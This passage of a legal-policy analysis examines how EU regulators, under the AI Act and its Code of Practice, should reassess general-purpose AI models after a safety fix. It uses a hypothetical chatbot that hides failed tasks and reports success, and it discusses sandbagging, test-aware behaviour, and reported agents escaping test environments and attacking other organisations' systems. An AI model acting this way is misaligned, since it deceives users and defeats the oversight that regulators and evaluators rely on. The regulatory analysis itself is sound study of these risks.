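# When fixing one AI risk creates another: how regulators should reassess updated models

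## Model updates, systemic risk and the question for a regulator

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, keeps changing it after release. Some changes add abilities, and others aim to reduce a risk revealed by a test, an incident or a regulator. Because a change that reduces one risk can disturb other behaviour, a regulator has to decide how much of that behaviour to recheck once the provider reports that the change worked. In the European Union this became a practical matter on 2 August 2026. From that day, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence,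 against providers by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers.

In a hypothetical case, the AI Office tests a chatbot model and finds that it gives too much help with cyberattacks. The provider retrains the model to refuse such requests, and it now passes the cyber test. Another test, which nobody had asked for, then shows that when the model fails at a long task, such as repairing a faulty program, it often hides the failure and reports success to the user. Nobody ran this test before the retraining, so nobody knows whether the old version did the same.

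The risk that the AI Office flagged has fallen, and the provider did what the regulator wanted. But users now rely on reports that may be false, and the retraining may be the reason. The AI Office's next step depends on how much this kind of change can disrupt a model, and on whether the AI Act allows the regulator to pursue hidden failures as a risk.

### How providers change a released model

A model update is any change to a released model or its safeguards that alters how the model behaves. The deepest change is further training, which alters the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that turn a user's request into an answer. A provider can also leave the parameters alone and rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. It can add or adjust a filter, often a separate and smaller model, that blocks dangerous requests or answers. It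 can connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can also allow more computing at run time, so that the model works on a problem for longer before answering, which can let it solve harder tasks with the same parameters. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is a voluntary EU code that providers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. It lists further training, extra tools and more run-time computing among the changes that may undermine an earlier finding that a model's risks are acceptable.

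Outsiders often cannot see which of these things a provider has done. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to a model's parameters from changes to the surrounding system, which includes prompts, filters, tools and run-time computing. They observe that governance rules mostly address the parameters, although many changes happen in the surrounding system. They examined the public documents of nine providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one described in the safety documents. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered several versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn that unannounced updates can weaken safety constraints as well as break functions in software that depends on the model. The AI Office's first job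 in the invented case is therefore to establish which version, with which prompt and filters, each of the two tests examined.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the retrained chatbot is still the same model. Everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run is part of that model's lifecycle, and the provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks throughout. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

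### Why retraining is unlike a software patch

A programmer who patches ordinary software changes the lines that do a particular job. The patch can still break something, but the other lines stay the same, and the programmer can trace which parts of the program call on the changed ones. A model has no separate lines for refusing cyber requests. To retrain it, the provider typically gives it many examples, adjusting its parameters slightly each time to bring its output closer to the desired one. The same parameters also produce the model's poems, computer code and reports on its own work, so training on refusals can change any of these. Some methods confine the training to a small set of parameters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, 2026) sorts the available techniques by, among other things, how long their effect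 persists and how much of the model's structure they change. A regulator would want to know both about any fix.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports an experiment that compared retraining with direct editing as ways to repair very small networks for clinical decisions. Retraining on the original schedule repaired every network, but it changed 432 or 433 of the 433 parameters and made a median of three correct decisions wrong, with a maximum of 114. When a language model edited the parameters directly, it changed a median of three parameters, and 14 of its 16 repairs broke no correct decisions. Networks this small cannot stand in for a chatbot, but the retraining results show that an update can change nearly every parameter and still typically spoil only a few decisions.

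It is also hard to undo only part of a retraining. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) reports experiments in which direct changes to shared parameters left a lasting drift in behaviour, whereas removing a separate add-on restored the original behaviour exactly. A provider that has kept a copy of the old model can restore it, but doing so also restores its help with cyberattacks.

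Lighter updates also cause unintended changes in behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026) found that methods that suppress harmful answers by adjusting a model's internal signals often made the model refuse harmless requests. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports that one round of edits to the written instructions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) repaired 26 tasks but broke 46. Instructions do have the advantage that the provider can delete them.

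### What makes a risk systemic

Two definitions determine whether the hidden failures concern the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A fix can reduce either factor. Teaching the chatbot to refuse makes a successful cyberattack less likely, while cutting its access to tools might limit the damage an attack could do. The legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes to Article 3 in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not alter this definition or the definition of systemic risk.

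A systemic risk must meet three further conditions, which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, treat one by one:

- It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
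- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and supply the results to others.

The main difficulty is how to interpret the word "specific". If it refers to a category of risk, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation. If it covers any capability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, many risks qualify, including false statements and discrimination on a large scale. Hacker and colleagues would like a broader law but conclude that a middle reading prevails, in which a risk is specific when its level (probability and severity combined) is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call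 the requirement that a risk be specific the core of the definition, and they expect only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

On the middle reading, the chatbot's help with cyberattacks is an easy case, provided that it helps attackers much more than older models do. The hidden failures are a harder case. A weak model that misreports its work does little harm because few people would trust it with a long job, but a strong one may do a week of unchecked programming inside products from hundreds of companies, and it would misreport its work there too. This argument depends on how people use the model, which a test score alone cannot show. Recital 110 of the Act offers some support. This explanatory passage, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's edition of the text, mentions unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human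 intent" and states that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life.

The chatbot is still subject to the systemic-risk rules after passing the cyber test, because the European Commission does not accept a mitigation (a measure that reduces a risk) as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class.

### When a changed tendency counts

Suppose the retraining had instead made the chatbot more inclined to flatter users. That would be a change in propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). Flattery is irritating and sometimes harmful, but weaker models flatter too, and undeserved praise for a user's poem has no significant impact on the Union market. To call the tendency a systemic risk, the AI Office would have to explain how it could cause large-scale harm, for instance by damaging the mental health of millions of users, and show that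 the danger is markedly greater with the most advanced models.

Propensities still matter under the Code of Practice because it lists them among the sources of systemic risk. Its glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or in combination with others. Its examples of propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways such as deceiving people, and unreliability. Flattery is not on the list, though Samwald and colleagues describe it as non-exhaustive.

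The Code also lists four systemic risks that every provider following it must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chatbot's hidden failures could fairly easily fall under loss of control, which the Code says may emerge from deception, defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Flattery would have to count as harmful manipulation, but a model that is merely too agreeable poorly fits the Code's description of that risk as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

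Legal scholars have criticised the Act's concept of systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that it stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do. Carey considers the test for high-impact capabilities circular because it measures models against the best current models. The Act also presumes such capabilities once training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and Carey objects that this threshold does not identify which harms the law should prevent. That leaves much of the decision to the companies that build the models. Hacker and colleagues argue that the definition is too narrow, since smaller and older models can also do widespread harm, and a model can lose its classification merely because newer ones overtake it.

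Carey was commenting on drafts of the Code, and the final version removes some of the uncertainty. It lists cyber offence as a systemic risk, so the AI Office does not have to argue that a model's help with cyberattacks counts as one. The criticism is stronger for harms that the Code does not list, and the side effects of a fix can easily be among them. The regulator must then show from the definition alone that the harm is a systemic risk, against a provider that knows the model better.

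### What a fix can leave behind

Three different things could be wrong with the chatbot after its retraining, and each calls for different evidence.

Part of the flagged risk may remain. The model may refuse every question in the cyber test and still help an attacker who rewords the request or splits it into innocent-looking parts. This residual risk is the easiest to look for, since the regulator already knows the subject and only has to test it more thoroughly.

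An existing risk may have become worse without crossing from acceptable to unacceptable. Perhaps the previous version hid one failure in a hundred, which the provider judged acceptable, and the rate has since doubled but is still within the provider's limit. Or the rate was already too high and has risen further. The regulator would still want to know about the increase in either case.

A risk is new if it was absent or acceptable before the update and is unacceptable after it. If the old chatbot hid failures rarely enough to be acceptable and the retrained one hides them too often, the hidden failures are a new risk, even though the old chatbot also hid some. A few more refusals of harmless questions would normally not be a new risk, even if they annoyed users.

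The unrequested test measures the model only after the retraining, so it cannot show whether a risk is old or new. The AI Office would need the provider to run the same test on a stored copy of the old version, with the same prompt, filters and tools. If the provider had changed anything besides the refusal training between the two versions, the cause of even a clear difference could be disputed.

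There are four main views of how far reassessment should go after a fix. The narrowest is that the regulator should check only whether the flagged risk has fallen far enough. The broadest is that the provider should have to reassess the whole model after every fix. The third is that the depth of reassessment should depend on the change, so new parameters would require more work than a new line in the system prompt. The fourth is that reassessment should determine whether the model's total risk is acceptable, counting both what the fix removed and what it added.

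## What the law requires when a model changes

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the main duties of a provider whose model carries systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft. Although the article does not mention fixes, the duty to assess covers risks from a model's development and use, so the provider in the invented case had that duty before, during and after the retraining.

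The Code of Practice breaks this general duty into steps. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. We assume that the chatbot's provider has signed.

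### The assessment after a mitigation

Measure 1.2 of the Code describes a full assessment in four steps. The provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again from the first step.

Whether the provider examines hidden failures depends mostly on whether it identifies them as a risk. Under Measure 2.1, it must list the risks that could be systemic and add the four that the Code makes compulsory. It must take into account incidents, its own monitoring and any relevant information from the AI Office. Once the AI Office passes on the result of the unrequested test, the provider can no longer omit hidden failures just because they were not on its previous list. Until then, it has to think of them itself. Loss of control is one of the four compulsory risks, but the provider chooses which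 scenarios to examine under it.

For each risk on the list, the provider then works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The Code allows rough estimates, and a label such as "moderate" can be enough.

Under Measure 4.1, the provider decides whether risks are acceptable using criteria that it writes in advance and must justify. For the compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may also include propensities in the tiers. Tiers based only on capabilities could miss the chatbot's problem, because a model can start to hide failures without gaining any new ability and so stay in the same tier. The provider would still have to allow a safety margin for changes in the sources of risk, which under the Code include propensities. If it relied on capability tiers alone,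 it would have trouble explaining how it had allowed for those changes.

Measure 4.1 also requires that each identified risk and the overall risk be acceptable. The retrained chatbot therefore cannot qualify on its lower cyber risk alone. If hidden failures count as loss of control, that risk must be acceptable on its own. The Code leaves it to the provider to explain how it determines the overall risk, including whether a decrease in one risk may offset an increase in another.

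Measure 4.2 comes closest to specifying how far to look after a fix. When a provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, put mitigations in place and then do another round of risk identification, analysis and acceptance. Because the new round starts with identification, a provider that reran only the cyber test would skip a step.

Measure 1.2 limits this duty by letting the provider reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For example, the provider could keep its analysis of biological weapons if it had good reason to think that the refusal training had not affected the model's behaviour in that area. The duty is also limited because the provider judges first what is still appropriate, and the AI Office sees that judgement afterwards.

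The other limit is that Measure 4.2 applies only when the provider, not the AI Office, has determined that a risk is unacceptable or soon will be. If the provider insists that the chatbot's help with cyberattacks was within its limits all along, and that it retrained the model only to settle the matter, the duty to start another round would have to come from a different measure.

### When the assessment must come before release

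Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, in which a provider explains to the AI Office why its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change that the provider is releasing, the provider must complete both the update and a full assessment before the release. If the cause is something else, such as an incident or a better testing method, the provider has a reasonable time to respond.

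The refusal training is a deliberate change, but whether it undermines the explanation is debatable. The provider could argue that a model which refuses more cyber requests gives the AI Office less reason to worry, which strengthens the explanation. The AI Office could reply that the Code's examples of undermining include any material change in propensities through further training, with no exception for improvements. The purpose of the retraining was also to change a propensity. And the explanation on file covers every systemic risk but is based on tests that the provider ran on the old version.

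The AI Office has the better argument. Samwald and colleagues call for a purposive reading of the Code, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A provider cannot know that retraining improved the model overall until it has checked more than the behaviour it was trying to change. The argument is weaker for a new sentence in the system prompt or a slightly stricter filter, which may not be a material change, though the Code gives no threshold for materiality.

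Some of what the report must contain would help settle such a dispute. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must state in advance the foreseeable conditions in which its explanation would no longer hold. A provider that listed retraining of the refusal behaviour could hardly deny later that an update was due. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe the limitations of its safety mitigations. The Code's example is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to detect. The same measure calls for a comparison of test scores across model versions, but for hidden failures there is no earlier score to compare.

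The rule on timing creates a practical problem because the old version keeps helping attackers while the full assessment runs. The Code allows a provider acting in good faith to deliver its report up to 15 business days late, but this extension doesn't cover the assessment. The Code's solution is for the provider to restrict or withdraw the old version in the meantime, which the provider will like much less than releasing the fix at once.

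Even without a triggering change, a provider must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include one for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a set amount of time or further training, and widens the assessment if the results warrant it.

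### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office usually starts by asking for documents and information under Article 91. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The article does not limit the evaluation to the risk that prompted it, so an evaluation that began with cyberattacks can go on to examine hidden failures.

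The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to request the model's parameters and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which tests to prepare for.

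It is less certain that the AI Office could obtain the old chatbot. The Commission's guidelines treat all versions as one model, so a request for access could probably cover a stored version from before the fix. But the regulation does not require the provider to keep one. The Code requires providers to keep documentation for ten years after a model's release, but the AI Office could not run a new test on descriptions and old test results.

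After an evaluation the Commission can request action. The Commission's official online text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, contains three powers:

- The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign providers.
- It may request mitigation where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level.
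- It may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 does not list Article 55, so it gives the Commission no express power to order a provider to repeat an assessment that it did badly. The Commission could argue that a new assessment is part of a proper mitigation, or it could open proceedings to fine the provider for infringing Article 55. In practice, the threat of a fine may be enough to make the provider repeat the assessment.

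The AI Office can request mitigation only if the concern comes from an evaluation under Article 92, and this condition also matters for the hidden failures. If a university laboratory ran the unrequested test, its result could persuade the AI Office to begin an evaluation, but the AI Office would have to establish the problem itself before requesting a further fix. The text sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also permits interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has made a prima facie finding of infringement.

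### Whether a settled case can reopen

A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments. Suppose the chatbot's provider promises, in talks with the AI Office, to retrain the model until it passes the cyber test. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may make that promise binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". In this example, it does so before anyone discovers the hidden failures.

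Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation seems at first to deal with this, because it allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if the systemic risks that the model poses at Union level change significantly. The Commission can also reopen them if the provider broke its commitments, if the measures did not work, or if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

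But Article 6(2) applies to proceedings closed under Article 6(1), which are proceedings that may end in a fine under Article 101 of the Act. Article 1 of the regulation limits its procedural part in the same way. The legal basis also supports this reading. The European Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed rules for evaluations and fines, while Article 93 gives it no power to make implementing rules. Article 5(2) of the regulation confirms that the Commission can use its other powers without opening fine proceedings. The Commission can therefore make a declaration under Article 93(3) without having opened any proceedings that could be reopened under Article 6(2).

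The regulation refers to commitments under Article 93(3), so its drafters evidently expected the two procedures to interact. The Commission might open fine proceedings, accept commitments and close the proceedings as a result. Article 6(2) would then let the Commission resume the case for a fine. But it does not provide for withdrawing the declaration itself, and a fine requires an infringement, not just a new risk. The drafting is loose in places. For example, it mentions measures requested under Article 93(3), although requests come under Article 93(1).

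Older EU laws are clearer about when a case can be reopened. Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the main competition enforcement regulation, allows the Commission to make a company's commitments binding and conclude that there are no longer grounds for action. The article's next paragraph lets the Commission reopen the case if any of the facts behind the decision changes materially, the company breaches its commitments, or the parties supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Article 71 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains the same three grounds. The AI Act repeats the Digital Services Act's phrase "no further grounds for action" but omits the paragraph on reopening.

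A provider would argue that the legislators deliberately left out the usual formula, so the declaration is final. The Commission would argue that the declaration extends only as far as the commitments, which Article 93(3) describes as addressing "a systemic risk", so a declaration about cyberattacks leaves it free to investigate hidden failures under Article 92 without reopening anything. The Commission's reading is more convincing because the provider's duties under Article 55 continue whatever the Commission has declared. No court has yet ruled on the point.

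If the retrained chatbot still gave some attackers too much help, however, that would be the same systemic risk that the commitments addressed, and the provider could make a much stronger argument from the declaration. Without a reopening clause, the Commission may therefore find it easier to pursue a new risk than what remains of the old one.

The grounds for reopening also differ in substance. Under competition law or the Digital Services Act, retraining a model would probably count as a material change in the facts, whatever its effect. But Article 6(2) requires a significant change in the systemic risks. If the old chatbot hid its failures just as often, only the regulator's knowledge has changed, not the risk. The AI Office could then try to argue that it closed the case on incomplete information. It could also point out that the list of grounds in Article 6(2) is open, because it begins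 with "including", whereas the lists in the two older laws are closed.

The Commission can avoid much of this trouble when it accepts the commitments. TikTok promised to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU and not to launch another to get round the withdrawal, and in August 2024 the Commission made those promises binding under the Digital Services Act. The chatbot's provider could likewise commit to keeping the old version and testing it alongside the new one.

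### The other meaning of "reassess"

The AI Act uses the word "reassess" for general-purpose models, but in a different sense. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less computing power than the Act's threshold. Article 52(5) lets the provider ask the Commission to reassess whether the designation still applies. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and wait at least six months after the designation.

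This procedure can only relieve a provider of duties. It does not require anyone to examine the side effects of an update and does not apply to a model that entered the class by crossing the computing threshold. A law firm's advice that the Act provides for "reassessment" may refer only to this procedure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week. The later date, a Saturday,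 may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on that weekend.

One set of requests concerned copyright and training data, and the other concerned safety. According to Euractiv, the safety requests covered protection of the models against theft, outside evaluators' access to them, providers' handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. The published accounts do not mention a question about how providers reassess a model after a fix, although the question on monitoring is closely related.

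Incidents during the summer gave the requests some urgency. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could evaluate models, request mitigation and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His reply was a public reminder of what Article 93 allows, and he did not announce action against any model.

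The Commission at first would not name the recipients of its formal requests, so it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Virkkunen confirmed in October that they were, and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent the two American companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

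Two of the Commission's November questions are relevant to fixes and their side effects. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could at least help the Commission notice if a company's response to one problem has made another harder to see.

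By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that month that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings with a view to fines and later closes them without imposing any, the reopening clause in Article 6(2) could have its first practical test.

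The cases may be a poor guide to how the law treats updates. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The invented chatbot doesn't raise this problem, because it was on the market throughout.

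Staffing will also limit how much the AI Office can check. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Soares. A team that size cannot repeat a full assessment of every important update from every large provider, so it will mostly read what providers send. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

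### California and New York

Two American state laws explicitly cover changed models, but they require less. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

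California's SB 53 covers a much narrower range of harm than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The chatbot's help with cyberattacks might reach that level, but its hidden failures probably would not. The law treats deception by a model as a reportable incident only if the model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Misleading a user about a faulty program does not meet that test.

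Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it into line with California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to go back to identifying risks after it applies a mitigation. Users and researchers can read the report required under the state laws, whereas the full Model Report under the EU Code goes only to the AI Office.

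### Which duties are explicit

The explicit duties are mostly in the Code, and they bind only providers that choose to rely on it. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable and mitigates it must repeat the assessment, starting with risk identification, and may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. If a deliberate change materially undermines the signatory's earlier explanation, it must complete the full assessment before release.

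A provider outside the Code has to infer all of this from the general duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The inference is fairly safe for a large retraining, because the provider would struggle to claim it had assessed the risks of the model it now sells if every test predated the retraining. The inference is much less safe for a small change to a prompt or filter, and Article 55 gives no guidance on which changes require a new assessment.

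Even a signatory to the Code can dispute whether a successful safety fix undermines its earlier explanation, and the Code does not expressly require it to keep the old version for comparison. Article 92 clearly allows the Commission to evaluate a model for risks beyond the one flagged, but it is unclear whether the Commission can order a new assessment. It is also unclear whether the Commission can act on a new risk after a declaration under Article 93(3), though the wording of that provision favours the Commission.

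## The case for checking only the flagged risk

Under the narrowest of the four views, a regulator reassessing a fixed model checks only the risk it flagged. In the chatbot's case, the AI Office would test whether the retrained model still gives attackers too much help. If the remaining risk were acceptable, the Office would close the case. It would leave hidden failures and other side effects to the provider, unless separate evidence justified a new case.

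The industry groups that come closest to this view were writing about related questions, such as when the Commission may reopen a case or how often a provider must update its paperwork, but most of their reasoning also applies here.

### The right to a final decision

A provider that has spent months answering a regulator's questions wants to know when the case is over. Its customers do too, because a company will hesitate to build a product on the chatbot if the Commission might restrict it next year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that companies will worry less about fines than about orders to stop using a system until they can prove compliance. Such an order remains possible while a case is open.

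CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argued for finality in its April 2026 response to the Commission's draft implementing regulation. The draft let the Commission reopen closed proceedings "at any time", which in CCIA Europe's view created "a permanent state of legal uncertainty". The association wanted the Commission to justify any reopening and to limit it to "significant new evidence relevant to the initial proceedings". If the initial proceedings concerned cyberattacks, a test showing that the chatbot hides failed work would be significant and new but hardly relevant, so the Commission would have to start a separate case.

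"Permanent" was an exaggeration, at least for fines. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that reported on the draft, the Commission would have five years from an infringement to impose a fine, or up to ten if investigative steps restarted that period. But if the infringement is continuing, the five years begin only when the conduct stops. A provider that never assesses the side effects of its fix may be infringing for as long as it sells the model.

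The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 6(2), the clause on reopening cases, no longer includes the words "at any time". The Commission now needs a formal decision to reopen a case, and EU law requires it to give reasons for its decisions, which partly provides the justification that CCIA Europe wanted. PPC Land's account of the draft mentions only two of the clause's four grounds for reopening: ineffective measures and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. The recitals cite legal certainty in general terms but do not explain the new wording, and the timing does not prove that industry's objections caused it.

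In practice the Commission has given up little. The final text sets no deadline for reopening, and its list of grounds is open-ended. The Commission also did not limit itself to evidence relevant to the initial proceedings.

The argument for finality is strongest when the facts can no longer change. A company that fixed prices five years ago cannot change what it did, so after a full investigation it can fairly ask for the matter to be closed. The chatbot's provider will change the model again, perhaps within weeks, and a decision about the August version cannot sensibly clear the November one. But the provider can fairly ask the Commission not to reopen the case against the same version just because it now takes a stricter view of the same evidence.

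### Proportionality and a question with an answer

In the same consultation, BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to access models only as far as is "necessary and proportionate for the stated evaluation purpose". It also asked for a structured dialogue first, since the provider's own documents might resolve the concern. CCIA Europe called access to the model a last resort. Both associations were worried mainly about trade secrets and security, and neither discussed side effects. Even so, tying access to a stated purpose favours a narrow check. If the AI Office obtains access because it suspects that the chatbot helps attackers, it should have a further reason before using that access to examine everything else.

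The final regulation sets a milder limit, requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The European Commission chooses those objectives, so it could include both cyberattacks and the side effects of the retraining. Whether that would be proportionate depends on how likely such side effects are.

A narrow check also has a clear end point. The AI Office can compare the new cyber score with the old chatbot's, and the provider has written down in advance how much risk it considers acceptable. Checking whether anything else has got worse could go on indefinitely, because there is always another behaviour to test. The provider cannot prove that nothing has changed, and two competent evaluators could disagree about when to stop looking.

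Focusing on the flagged risk matters more when time is short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) says that evaluators with brief access to a model can find obvious weaknesses with basic methods, but have too little time to design robust tests or bring out the model's full capabilities, so they have low confidence in their results. The AI Office will learn more about cyberattacks from four weeks spent on them than from four weeks divided among ten risks. Where attackers are already using the model, that deeper knowledge may be worth more than checking a wider range of risks.

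Even a single question can be hard to answer, though. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Similarly, a chatbot that recognised the cyber test and behaved well only during it would pass a narrow check.

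### What delay costs

A long evaluation does the most harm while the old chatbot is still helping attackers. Charnock and colleagues discuss an evaluation period of 20 business days, or four weeks, before release. They point out that longer evaluations may delay releases, and that a model can change so much during those weeks that the evaluators test something different from what the provider releases. A provider that made one safety fix a month and waited four weeks each time would have a model under evaluation almost continuously.

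None of the industry submissions cites a case in which a late fix to a general-purpose model hurt anyone. Ordinary software offers better evidence of the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes AI tools uncovering flaws and companies racing to patch them before hackers can use them. It also cites a Google report that attackers use AI to take security patches apart and learn which flaws to exploit. Releasing a patch therefore increases the danger to anyone who installs it late. The comparison fits downloaded models better than a chatbot that the provider runs on its own computers and can replace for everyone at once.

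The same article contains evidence against haste. During the week it covers, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the rush to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. After the patching, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it began installing over the summer. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe that the week's disruptions were "unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer".

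Warner's explanation may not fit every outage that week. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug without mentioning a patch. Still, two of the outages had a plausible link to a repair, and people noticed them because email or a network stopped working. A chatbot that hides its failures gives users no such signal. Microsoft's defect also counts against relying on a quick check, however broad, because the outage came months after the first installation.

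The need for speed can justify releasing an urgent fix after a narrow check, but it is a weak reason to end the review there. The AI Office could let the retrained chatbot replace the dangerous one based on the cyber test, then examine its other behaviour over the following weeks. The obstacle for signatories is that the Code requires a full assessment before some deliberate changes.

### Whether a full review discourages fixes

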